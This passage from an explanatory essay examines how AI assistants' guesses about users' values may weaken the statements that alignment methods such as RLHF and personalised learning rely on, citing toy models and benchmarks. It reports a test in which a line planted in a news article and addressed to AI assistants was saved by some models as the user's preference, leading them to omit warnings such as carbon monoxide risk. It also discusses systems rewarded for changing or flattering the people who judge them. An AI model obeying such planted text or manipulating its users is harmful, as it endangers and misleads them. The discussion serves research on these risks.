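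Premise 3 does not require a threshold. A slow, steady decline that lasted after people gave up their assistants would refute Margondai and colleagues' theory but support the premise. If people who had used an assistant heavily for years did as well as people who had not used one, that would count against both the theory and the premise.

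## What alignment methods lose if people's statements weaken

According to premise 4, alignment methods need statements that are independent of the assistant's inferences, and would not detect their loss. Developers use several methods, which depend on different people. If Ines could no longer say what she wants from work, that would directly harm a method that learns from her corrections, but might not affect one that learns from paid raters at all.

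### Whose statements each method uses

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that fits them. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly. The usual assumption is that a rater picks answer a over answer b with probability

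P(a over b) = σ(β(u_a − u_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

Here u_a and u_b are how good the rater really thinks each answer is, and β measures how consistently she picks the better one. If β is 1 and answer a is one unit better, she picks it 73% of the time. If β is 0, she picks at random.

Most of these choices come from paid raters. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that developers train models on the judgments of a few thousand people and then offer the models to billions, and that even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments. Developers can also use users' thumbs-up ratings, which would add judgments from assisted users. In the Claude conversations described earlier, users gave above-average ratings to conversations with a higher potential for distorted judgment.

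Personalised preference learning learns from one user instead of a crowd of raters. A developer can represent each user by a list of numbers, train a small add-on to the model for each user, or split the reward into a shared part and a part specific to the user. The simplest version puts notes about the user in the prompt, as ChatGPT's memory does. The evidence includes what the user says, such as ratings and corrections, and what she does, such as editing a draft or dropping a subject. In Ines's case, the user supplying this evidence has also read the assistant's verdict.

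Other methods infer goals from behaviour by looking for the goals that would make someone's actions most sensible. They often use the same formula, with actions in place of answers. An assistance game treats the person and the machine as partners who share one objective, which is hers. In the standard version, only she knows the objective at the start, so the machine has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept correction. Skill loss would therefore make a basic assumption of the method false, as well as adding errors to her answers.

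Finally, developers can write down principles and have a model judge which of two answers fits them better. The model's choices then replace the raters' choices. Anthropic called an early version of this method constitutional AI. The method depends on the developers' ability to say what they value, which a decline in Ines's ability would barely affect.

| Method | Whose evidence it uses | Exposure if users' statements weaken |
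|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on pairwise choices | Mostly paid raters | Low, unless raters rely on assistants too or developers add users' ratings |
| Personalised preference learning | The user | High |
| Inferring goals from behaviour | The user, through her actions | Moderate, since a guess can change actions as well as words |
| Assistance game | The user, through her actions and answers | High when the machine has to ask |
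| Written principles with AI feedback | The developers | Low |

By relying on written principles, a developer could protect the training process from assisted users but still make users' values more alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* presents a mathematical model of how assistants and their users' values change together. The model represents a developer's principles as a constant pull on every user towards the same point. Under this pull, subcultures became less distinct even when people had little influence on one another.

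### Less consistent answers

If people made more errors in stating their values, but the errors weren't biased in any direction, β would fall. How much alignment methods would lose depends on how close the options are in value.

When two answers are nearly equal in quality, the share of raters who pick the better one is roughly 1/2 + βd/4, where d is the difference in quality and β is how strongly that difference affects raters' choices. The standard error of this share is about 1 ÷ (2√n) for n choices, so a developer needs about 16 ÷ (βd)² choices to place the share two standard errors above one half. With d = 0.2 and β = 1, about 55% of raters pick the better answer, and the developer needs 400 choices. If β falls to 0.5, only 52.5% pick it, and the developer needs 1,600. Halving β quadruples the number of choices needed. It matters much less when one answer is clearly better. With d =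 4, the same fall in β lowers the share from 98% to 88%, and a handful of choices is enough in either case.

Noise does the most harm to personalised learning. A company that employs raters can pay for more comparisons to offset it, but Ines's assistant can learn only from Ines's choices, and she will never make 1,600 of them between nearly equal answers.

Noise is also fairly easy to detect. A developer can show raters the same pair twice, some weeks apart, and count how often they change their minds. If they do so more often than they used to, β has probably fallen. The claim that nobody would notice the loss is therefore weak for this kind of damage. If β fell equally for everyone, the reward model would still rank the same answers highest. The model can only learn the product of β and an answer's quality, so its scores would just move closer together.

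The situation is worse if some people lose more consistency than others. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X and 40% prefer Y. Those who prefer X have come to rely on assistants and now pick their real favourite only 60% of the time, while those who prefer Y still do so 90% of the time. The share of answers favouring X is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%. Y wins even though nobody has pushed any rater towards it, and collecting more answers from the same people would only make the wrong result look more certain.

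### Answers that lean one way

Seeing an assistant's guess can also push a person's choices in one direction. If the push towards answer b has size c, she picks a with probability σ(β(u_a − u_b) − c). Say a is better by 0.5 and c is 0.3. With β at 1, 55% of people still pick a. With β at 0.5, the push outweighs the difference in quality, and only 49% do. More data would then make the developer more confident that b is the better answer.

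Skill loss and report shift could make each other worse in this way. A person who is less sure of her own view would resist the assistant's view less. The calculation assumes that the assistant's push stays the same size while her consistency falls, which nobody has tested for values. The calculation fits the choice-blindness experiment in the park, where people corrected fewer reversals when their opinions were less extreme.

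Feedback contamination adds a further step, because the system then learns from the answers it has pushed. A small model with invented numbers shows what can happen. Let v be how much Ines values time at home, m the assistant's estimate of this, and r what she reports. She reports a mixture of the two:

r = (1 − λ)v + λm.

The assistant then moves its estimate halfway towards her report, so the new m is m + 0.5(r − m). Suppose v is 10, m starts at 0, and λ, the weight she gives the assistant's estimate, is 0.8. She reports 2. The assistant is wrong by 10 points but appears to be wrong by only 2, so it raises its estimate by 1. At this rate, the real error shrinks by 10% a round, and the assistant takes 22 rounds to get within one point of v. If she had ignored its estimate, the error would have shrunk by 50% a round, and the assistant would have taken 4 rounds.

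If v stays fixed, the estimate still reaches 10 eventually, and the contamination only delays it. The delay matters more if Ines's values change in the meantime. Suppose v also moves 10% of the way towards m each round, perhaps because she arranges her life around the assistant's advice.

| Rounds completed | What she values | Assistant's estimate | What she reports | Error the developer can see |
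|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| In the end | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

With λ at 0, they would have met at 8.3. Her values would still have moved a little, but the assistant would have moved more. They end in perfect agreement either way, so a developer who checked only whether the assistant agreed with its users could not tell which had happened.

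Agreement can be just as uninformative when values change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If v rises by one point a round, perhaps because Ines's father is getting worse, the assistant ends up 2 points behind when λ is 0 and 10 points behind when λ is 0.8. The visible error settles at 2 points in both cases, because when λ is 0.8 her reports reflect only one-fifth of the gap.

Setting λ to 0.8 makes the effect easy to see, but that is probably too high, since people's ratings of sitcoms and jokes moved by at most about a third of the change in the prediction. With λ at 0.3, Ines and the assistant would meet at 7.8, not far below 8.3. People may defer more about their values than about jokes, but there is no good estimate of how much. There is also no good estimate of how fast values move towards an assistant's description of them, which affects the result at least as much.

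A developer could also measure λ by hiding the assistant's estimate from a random group of users in the first round. Those users would report 10, while the others would report 2. The test has to come early because once Ines's values had reached 5, she would sincerely report 5 whether or not she saw the estimate. The developer could then detect the change only by comparing users with people who had never used the assistant. So Premise 4 is right that standard measures of agreement would miss the loss, but an early test could detect it.

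### Systems that benefit from changing people

The assistant in this example gains nothing by changing Ines's values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general mathematical model of the harder case, in which training rewards a system for changing the person who judges it.

Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to score everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change this state, so the same action can score well by the standards of the person as she is now and badly by those of the person she was.

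In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want to see. The first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. The total is positive by the third exposure, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur scores highest by converting him. Recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have roughly this objective.

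Scoring everything by Bob's original standards can keep people from changing their values, even though it seems safer. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the developer learned his preferences, the best policy would be to keep him believing in them, and to draw him back if he began to stop. Learning his preferences again every few months might not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same. Using original standards could also harm someone whose original wish was a mistake. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet, and the system encourages him, but he turns out to hate it. By his original standards, the system should keep encouraging him.

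RLHF as companies usually practise it resembles scoring an answer by the person's final state, since raters judge the answer after reading it. An answer that persuades them through flattery, an air of authority or omission gets the same credit as one that persuades them on its merits. Such influence also works on paid raters who have never used a personal assistant, so excluding assisted users from the data does not prevent it.

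One proposed remedy is to make systems short-sighted, which rules out plans to change someone gradually over many steps. But because clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust only later, a short-sighted system will choose it where a more far-sighted one would not. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's selves a system should serve. Each could either encourage harmful influence or make the system too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious allows a plan only if all the person's possible selves would prefer it to having no system, and in several of the examples the only plan that meets this condition is to do nothing.

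These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The framework also does not represent report shifts separately. If Bob's ratings rose because he had seen a predicted score, the mathematics could treat this as a change in his reward function even if he enjoyed the material no more than before. For Ines, it matters a great deal whether her values or only her words have changed. The framework's definition of influence is more useful for her case. It compares what happens to a person's reward function with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Researchers could estimate that only with people who do not use the system, as in the test for λ.

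### Assistants tied to past preferences

An assistant can also affect people's values just by lagging behind them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates people who try to adapt to changing conditions while their assistants pull them towards estimates of their values based on their past. With the default settings, the assistant moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the user's current values at each step. The user moves a tenth of the way towards the estimate and a twentieth of the way towards the values that would suit present conditions.

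In the exact solution for a single user and assistant, the user ends up 40 steps behind the changing conditions with these settings. She would be 20 steps behind with no pull from the assistant, and 120 behind with a pull five times as strong. The distance between user and assistant is 10 steps in every case, because it depends only on how fast conditions change and how fast the assistant learns. A developer who tracked how well assistants matched their users would see the same figure whether people were keeping up or falling far behind. The contaminated reports in Ines's example led to the same problem. In this model, the assistant reads people's values directly instead of relying on reports, so any damage is a change in the values themselves.

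People in the simulation keep using an assistant as long as it matches them, so use stayed high among strongly influenced users even after a sudden change left both them and their assistants out of date. Assistants that updated faster did much less harm. However, the model assumes that some set of values is best suited to current conditions, and it counts anyone who departs from that set as poorly adapted, whether she is keeping an unpopular conviction on principle or her assistant is holding her back.

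Real assistants do seem to have trouble keeping up with changes in people's preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Some users mentioned an event that had changed their preferences but didn't say what they now wanted. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct advice. When a preference had changed, one of the five possible replies suited the old preference.

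The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 models chose the outdated reply in more than a quarter of their mistakes, the share expected if mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. It may also have been hard to deduce a new preference from an event, for example that someone who became chief executive would no longer like Socratic discussion.

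When Li and colleagues added one sentence stating the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 points, which is the result that matters most for Premise 1. Giving those models only the relevant conversations from the six months had not helped. So a plain statement from the user supplied something the models had failed to work out from a long record. The users were simulated, but the result is close to what Premise 1 claims, and it suggests what an assistant would lose if Ines stopped telling it when her priorities changed.

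Such changes are common enough to matter. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Before a planned event, participants rated six preferences it might affect, and they rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these changes were probably the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) looked for patterns in a million records of what people engaged with online. Interest kept returning to the same category in 77% of the patterns and faded in 13%. In the same paper's tests, assistants often failed on interests that had lapsed, such as planning a cruise or making resin art.

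An assistant can have new information about a person in memory and still rely on outdated information. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a system for managing what assistants remember, describes such a failure in its own system. A user who once liked predictable outings later talked about exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. A cousin then suggested a six-hour guided tour with every minute scheduled. The system retrieved both the old preference and the new one, but it never established that the new one had replaced the old, and it still used the old preference in its advice.

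Even a current preference can also be the wrong one to apply. For example, someone who likes short answers may not want one about a gas leak. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether an assistant recognizes such cases by giving it the same preference and request in two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where the assistant should set it aside.

Cahyono measured how much harm such a preference can do, using 100 everyday decisions that each had two or three points the user needed to know. With neutral notes in memory, 4% to 16% of answers left out at least one of these points, depending on the model. Adding a note that the user prefers short, simple answers raised the range to 12% to 64%. Of the answers that left out a point, 78% to 96% gave no sign that anything was missing. In one case, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of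 the rain. A model whose notes said that the user wanted very short answers without warnings replied, "Under an eave or awning," and did not mention carbon monoxide.

That note came from a line the researchers had planted in a news article that the user asked the model to summarise, not from the user. The line was in plain view and addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved it as the user's own preference every time, and 93% and 84% of their later answers, respectively, lacked a critical point. The line had no effect on the answers of GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, so developers can prevent this.

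Silent gaps of this kind weaken feedback even when a user's judgment is sound, because she cannot complain about a warning she does not know she has missed. If she gives the answer a thumbs up, the developer learns only that she liked what she read. In one remedy Cahyono tested, the model looks at the user's profile only after listing what she must know. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than an instruction not to leave out important information. That instruction mostly led models to acknowledge that they had left something out.

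### Why alignment might lose less than this

The most direct objection is that paid raters are not the users whose values the assistants infer. What Ines's assistant tells her about her evenings does not affect a rater who has never heard of her. Raters presumably use assistants too, but one assistant may tell a rater that she values security while another tells a different rater that she values adventure, and these effects would partly cancel out. They would add up only if assistants tended to make the same guess about most people, such as that they want better work-life balance.

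This is a good reply for current RLHF, though it rests on little evidence about raters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that most data on how people judge AI come from a single moment, from systems that keep changing, or from people who know which system they are using. Earlier research had not examined whether people would later judge the same comparison differently because they themselves had changed. The reply also becomes weaker as developers move towards personalised learning, in which the user does the rater's job.

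Another objection is that people reveal what they want through what they do, even when they cannot put it into words. Suppose Ines reads a draft letter and writes "less formal". *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats follow-up messages like this as attempts to steer the assistant towards an answer she would find more satisfying. A single message is unreliable evidence, but the hypothesis is that the shifts many such messages cause in a model's internal representations share a stable part that points towards answers the user will prefer on future tasks. A person can correct a draft without being able to say what she values, so losing that ability should harm this kind of evidence less than it harms explicit statements.

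Corrections work best for things a user can see, such as tone, and are a poorer guide to why she wants something. *Do LLMs learn our preferences or just our behaviors*, a forum post, describes an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which the training examples always paired kindness with formal language and fairness with casual language. The researchers then swapped the styles to see whether the models had learned the value or the style. Across nine models, the models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, less often than chance. They chose correctly when the researchers told them which option expressed which value, so they could recognise the values but had not inferred that the user cared about them.

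Ines's record has the same weakness if all her past jobs with short hours also carried little responsibility. The assistant's guesses also influence people's behaviour, as the song experiments showed.

Inference may also become a better guide to people's values than what they say, since people explain their own choices poorly. If a developer can infer what Ines wants more accurately than she can state it, alignment methods lose little when her statements weaken.

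It is hard to tell whether the inference is more accurate, because tests usually compare it with what people say or choose, which the assistant may already have influenced. Li and colleagues used simulated users for a similar reason, because a real conversation does not record what someone wanted or when it changed. A developer who relied mainly on inference would therefore still need answers from some people the system had not influenced. A small group could be enough, perhaps a random sample of a few thousand users who stated their views before seeing any guess. That is a much more modest need than Premise 4 suggests, although the sample would show only how accurate the system is on average and would not reveal that it was wrong about Ines.

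Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that AI should be aligned with preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences do not fully capture people's values, and that developers should align an assistant with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good doctor, for example, does not try to maximise whatever a patient prefers at the moment. If assistants followed such standards, an error about Ines's evenings would matter less, because the assistant's basic conduct would not depend on it.

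But people would first have to agree on the standards, which would require them to say what they want from an assistant and give reasons that others could weigh. People seem to be worst at giving reasons, so a plausible reason borrowed from an assistant might go unnoticed more easily in such a discussion than in a rater's choice between two answers.

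## Whether an assistant can help people work out what they value

If people are bad at explaining what they want, an assistant might help them get better at it. Ines's assistant told her that she values time at home. It could instead have asked what she would do with her evenings, described a manager's typical week, and left the conclusion to her. If using such an assistant repeatedly made her better at stating her values unaided, the effect would be the opposite of the one described in Premise 3.

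To show that an assistant can help people work out what they value, researchers would have to find that people who had used it were later better at describing their values on their own. Most studies of helpful assistants measure something easier, such as whether the assistant makes better choices for its users or whether users liked its questions.

### Eliciting a preference and building one

Eliciting a preference means getting someone to state one she already has, while helping her build one means giving her the knowledge or experience she needs to form it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a new hiker buying boots. She can state her size and budget, but if she has never heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain she can safely walk on, she can't answer a question about it until someone explains it.

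Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics and sort the features of a product by what a person needs before she can form a preference:

- For a search feature, such as price, she only needs someone to ask.
- For an experience feature, such as whether a film builds tension slowly, she needs to see examples.
- For a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs an explanation.

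Jobs have all three kinds. Ines can say what salary she wants, but she might have to spend a day in each workplace to know which atmosphere suits her, and she might need someone to explain the two pension schemes.

To test the idea on real people, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, but they differed in which ones. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had requested, and 75% of the time after an explanation. However, any written preference counted as a success, and nobody checked whether participants would have given the same answer a week later or whether the examples had suggested it.

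### Simulated shoppers who learn

Saracay and colleagues turned this idea into CoPref, a model of a user who learns during a conversation, and CoShop, a test of how well AI agents help such users shop for clothes, films and books. Each simulated shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's record of purchases or high ratings. Her preferences are that item's features, but at first she is aware of only a few, on average about 4 of 37 for clothes. She becomes aware of another when the agent mentions it in a suitable way. A question is enough for a search feature, but an experience feature requires an example and a credence feature requires an explanation. She never forgets a preference once she has formed it.

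The agent can talk with the shopper for up to five turns. It then searches the catalogue alone and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences she has formed. The pair succeed if she picks the target. An agent can therefore recommend the target and still fail because the shopper doesn't recognise it.

None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three domains. GPT-5.2 reached 56% for clothes but only 6% for books, where the best model reached 20%. The models were good at searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it knew all the shopper's preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time when the shopper still had to form them. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples and explanations.

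The agents failed mainly because they taught the shoppers too little. None of them volunteered explanations, so shoppers formed no preferences about credence features. Most showed examples but described them using features the shopper already knew about. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something already said, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving two of the models a long record of the shopper's ratings and purchases to infer from did not make up for the lack of teaching. GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate fell from 36% to 24%, and the other model's fell from 19% to 13%.

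These figures may understate what assistants can do. Stronger models have appeared since, and some of the failures may come from the simulation, which used another language model to identify the features each message mentioned. In a check, that model was right about only 74% of questions.

A more basic limitation is that the shoppers' preferences exist before the conversation starts. Saracay and colleagues describe the shopper as constructing her preferences, but she can only uncover them, so an agent cannot talk her into wanting the wrong sweater. *AcCoRD* (2026), a later benchmark, adds shoppers who first ask for something unavailable, but the preference they fall back on is also fixed in advance. Such tests can show that an assistant fails to help people learn what they want, but not whether it has supplied the preference itself.

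### What questioning does for real people

The best evidence that reflection improves later statements comes from market research that didn't involve AI. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, Hauser, Dong and Ding (2014) studied preferences for cars, described by 53 features, and mobile phones, described by 22. Each participant made realistic choices between products, completed a structured questionnaire and described in their own words what they wanted. The order of these tasks varied. One to three weeks later, participants said which products they would consider buying.

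People's stated preferences predicted these later answers better if they had first worked through sufficiently demanding choices. If they had to describe their preferences before the choice tasks, that early description still interfered with the one they gave afterwards. UNSW BusinessThink's *Are your customers revealing their true preferences?* describes the risk as asking people to state preferences "cold".

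The improvement lasted for weeks, so it is relevant to people's skill as well as to what they say in the moment. But participants seem to have learned by making difficult choices themselves. An assistant that gave Ines a series of hard choices between imaginary jobs might have the same effect, but one that made the choices for her would take away the practice that helped.

Language models can also ask the questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a model interviewed people about their preferences in open-ended conversation, including what content they would like and what they thought was morally right. Systems built from these interviews were often more accurate than systems built from people's own written instructions, and the interviews took people similar or less effort. The questions also raised considerations people had not thought of. These experiments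 are good evidence that interviews help a system learn a person's preferences, but weaker evidence that they help the person understand herself, because they measured the system's accuracy. Ines could teach her assistant a great deal and still give the recruiter a vague answer.

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 people facing real decisions, such as whether to change jobs, marry or have a child. Participants first wrote down their thoughts without help. Then an AI agent questioned them for at least ten turns without giving advice. For half of them, the agent tracked how much they had said about their feelings, their circumstances and their past experience, and asked about whatever they had neglected. For the others, the same language model had instructions to broaden and deepen their thinking but didn't track what they had covered.

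Of the people with the adaptive agent, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them combine "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the others. The plain model, unlike the adaptive agent, drew its users towards analytical language however they had first written, which suggests that a questioner can change how people think about a decision without recommending anything. But the researchers measured thinking styles by counting types of words, and had no comparison group that kept writing alone. They also did not follow participants up, so the study cannot show whether either agent led to better decisions or clearer accounts of what people wanted. Ten participants complained that the agent only asked questions or said they had expected advice.

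*Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) reports a follow-up with 62 people in which the agent paused when it detected that someone had concentrated on one kind of consideration. It described the pattern without offering its own interpretation, then asked whether the person recognised it, what might explain it and what they wanted to discuss next. By default, the agent would have assumed that the person had neglected the other considerations, and would have changed the subject. Across 232 pauses, the most common explanation, at 28%, was that people had deliberately prioritised what mattered most. In another 20%, people described a psychological tendency of their own, such as rationalising bad feelings to avoid facing them. People whose conversations looked the same to the agent often gave different explanations.

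Ines's late forms are ambiguous in the same way. Asking her would at least raise possibilities the assistant had not considered. Her answer might still be wrong, given how poorly people explain their choices, and the study had no way to check participants' explanations. In 7% of the pauses, participants could give no reason.

### A change of mind about children

Helping someone work out what she values is harder when her values seem to have changed. Suppose Maya, who is 36, has told her assistant for three years that she wants a child. The assistant has helped her save money and find a fertility clinic, and has advised her against jobs abroad. Then she writes that she doesn't want children after all, and asks for help applying for a job in Singapore. Applications close on Friday.

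Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the assistant's difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An assistant that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever values the user now states, so it would help Maya apply. If she was only exhausted after a bad appointment, it would be helping her give up something she still wants. An assistant that "drops anchor" keeps to the values she started with, so it would go on reminding her about the clinic. If she has really changed her mind, it would be treating her decision as a lapse.

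Lang imagines an assistant that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer. Suppose the second model of a user, Maya, includes having children, and she rejects it. There are three possible explanations. The model may always have been wrong, perhaps because her partner was the one who wanted a child. She may have changed. Or the model may be right and she is denying it, through weakness of will or because she doesn't know her own mind. "I never wanted children" suggests the first explanation and "I no longer want them" the second, but she could say either if she were deceiving herself.

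Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the assistant and the user give each other reasons. The assistant might ask Maya what has changed, how she felt after the last appointment and whether she has had such doubts before. It would ask for more explanation of a large, sudden change than of a small one. It could not veto her decision, but it could decline to revise its picture of her until she had given reasons for the change. Feeling that she was betraying herself would be some evidence of weakness of will, while feeling estranged from her old hope would be some evidence that she had changed. Lang accepts that neither sign is conclusive.

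The signs may be especially misleading in Maya's case. She could feel guilty because her parents want grandchildren, or grieve for the life she had planned, and still be sure of her decision. Lang asks her to justify only the claim that her wishes have changed, not the fact that she doesn't want a child. But even this requires her to explain herself, and people seem to be worse at explaining themselves than at saying what they want. Maya may know that she no longer wants a child and have no idea why. On Doyle's account of first-person authority, the suddenness of her announcement would not be enough reason to overrule her.

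When the conversation doesn't settle the matter, Lang recommends that the assistant wait before updating its models. In practice, the assistant would keep its existing record that Maya wants a child. Waiting also has a downside for her, since applications for the job close on Friday and her chances of having a child fall with age. It might be better for the assistant to keep both of her statements with their dates, stop the reminders, and help with the application while pointing out which of her options the job would close off.

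Co-reasoning is a philosophical proposal, and Lang offers no test of whether an assistant could distinguish these cases. Today's assistants may well keep relying on people's old preferences without anyone having decided that they should, since the models in Li and colleagues' benchmark often acted on outdated preferences. Lang also holds that aspiring to something partly involves deciding, a view agentialists would welcome. If Maya has not yet decided whether she values something, the assistant's models cannot be right or wrong about it.

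### Recording why someone wants something

Maya's assistant would have been better prepared if it had recorded why she wanted a child. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems need "thick" models of value, which represent people's reasons and how their values fit together. An ordinary preference ranking can record that Maya put having a child above working abroad. But the ranking would be the same whether she longed to raise someone or wanted to please her mother, and those reasons would lead to different advice once her mother had died.

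Thick models of value are supposed to separate values from passing wants in two ways. They count only things most people would recognise as values, such as love or responsibility, and exclude fads and addictions. They also distinguish changes in values by how they came about. The system should respect a change if the person reconsidered what was important and would endorse the result after further reflection, but treat it as drift if it came from pressure or manipulation. In one of Edelman and colleagues' examples, a user asks about health, and the assistant establishes that she means "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible.

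Edelman and colleagues say that such a model limits the form a value can take without favouring particular values, much as grammar limits the form of sentences without dictating what people say. But someone still has to decide whether an evening spent scrolling is an addiction or a hobby, and what Maya would endorse after reflection. If the assistant guides that reflection, her endorsement may be partly the assistant's doing. A user who reads that she wants vitality and joy may agree as readily as Ines agreed that she values time at home. In their comparison of approaches, Edelman and colleagues list thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

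### When the helper supplies the values

Even an assistant told to stay neutral can affect the values people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans write advice for strangers facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city their partner would not choose. After each dilemma, participants completed part of the values questionnaire that Yun and colleagues used. For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

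After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, mostly because they rated their own success and status higher. The effect was similar for all three models (d = 0.37 to 0.51). By the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI, the difference had nearly disappeared. People who rated the AI more highly were not detectably more likely to have shifted.

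Participants did not see a guess about themselves, so this was not a report shift in the sense used here. The quick recovery also suggests that the conversation caused no lasting change in values and no loss of skill. But people often consult an assistant while making a decision, and even a ten-minute change in priorities can affect a choice such as whether to accept a job. The cause is less certain than the effect, because participants who talked to a model spent several minutes longer on the task, and the extra thinking may have mattered more than anything the model wrote. Participants were also advising strangers, and they might hold to their priorities more firmly in a decision of their own.

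The common direction matters for alignment because influences in the same direction don't cancel out. Other findings also suggest that assistants lean in particular directions. Yun and colleagues found that their model tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) looks for such leanings in the models themselves by having three of them choose between options in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums.

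A personalised adviser may shape the values it is meant to describe, a risk Lang calls the Interference Problem. A user who thinks the assistant knows her better than she does may accept a false claim about herself and then make it true by living accordingly. Lang replies that advertisers, friends and families already influence people's values, often without their consent, and suggests that assistants should by default give factual, minimally biasing answers. The results of the "thinking partner" experiment suggest that this default may not be enough, since those models were already instructed not to push.

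### Four designs and what they could prevent

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) offers a general framework for decision support that preserves people's autonomy. It divides autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgments, and authenticity, which requires that a person's values be her own. To protect competence, it recommends warning users when a system may be failing, dividing roles carefully between person and machine, and training people in ways that preserve their skills. To protect authenticity, it recommends the right kinds of friction, small obstacles that make people stop and think before choosing.

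Buijsman and colleagues accept some losses of skill. A programmer who codes less well alone but better with an assistant may have lost nothing that matters. They consider losing control over one's values much more serious. They cite, among other evidence, a study in which students reviewed one another's work with AI prompts and wrote shorter, more generic comments when the prompts were taken away. They concede that this may show that the students came to depend on the prompts without learning a new skill, rather than that they lost an old one.

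The table compares four more specific designs under each of the four meanings of erosion. The entries are predictions from the evidence so far, since no study has tested any of these designs against all four meanings.

| Design | Report shift | Value change | Skill loss | Disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before showing the guess | Preserves an answer the guess has not affected | Can reveal it, if the assistant asks again later | May help, through practice | Prevents it on the questions asked |
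| Show uncertainty | May reduce it | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect, unless doubt makes her think |
| Let users edit the profile | Can correct a wrong guess, or cause a shift | Keeps the profile up to date | Little effect | Gives a little practice |
| Hold back inferences at intervals | Gives it time to fade | Can reveal it, if it persists | Can reveal it, and may prevent it | Interrupts it |

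Asking first is the easiest way to get a statement that the assistant's current guess has not influenced. It would take Ines a minute to write down what she wants from work before reading the assistant's view. Tarvirdians and colleagues showed that people can usually offer an explanation when the agent withholds its own, but they had no comparison group that saw the agent's explanation first. Hauser and colleagues' results suggest that a hasty first answer may make later ones worse. The assistant could give Ines some difficult choices before asking what she values, but that would take much longer, and few people would do it for every question. Asking first would also not remove the influence of earlier conversations.

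Showing uncertainty burdens the user very little. The main evidence that it helps comes from the warning in the sitcom experiment, and that result was inconclusive. For values, knowing how uncertain to be is harder than showing the uncertainty. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems can be confidently wrong and that measuring their uncertainty is still a serious challenge. An assistant that wrote "I'm 70% sure you value time at home" might only make a poor guess look scientific. It could instead give the evidence for its guess, such as three complaints about late meetings, so that Ines could object that she had been complaining about her boss. Yun and colleagues' participants saw such evidence and reasoning. Some of them pushed back when the model made too much of what they happened to have mentioned or missed cultural nuances, but the man who changed his view of national security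 had also read the model's reasoning.

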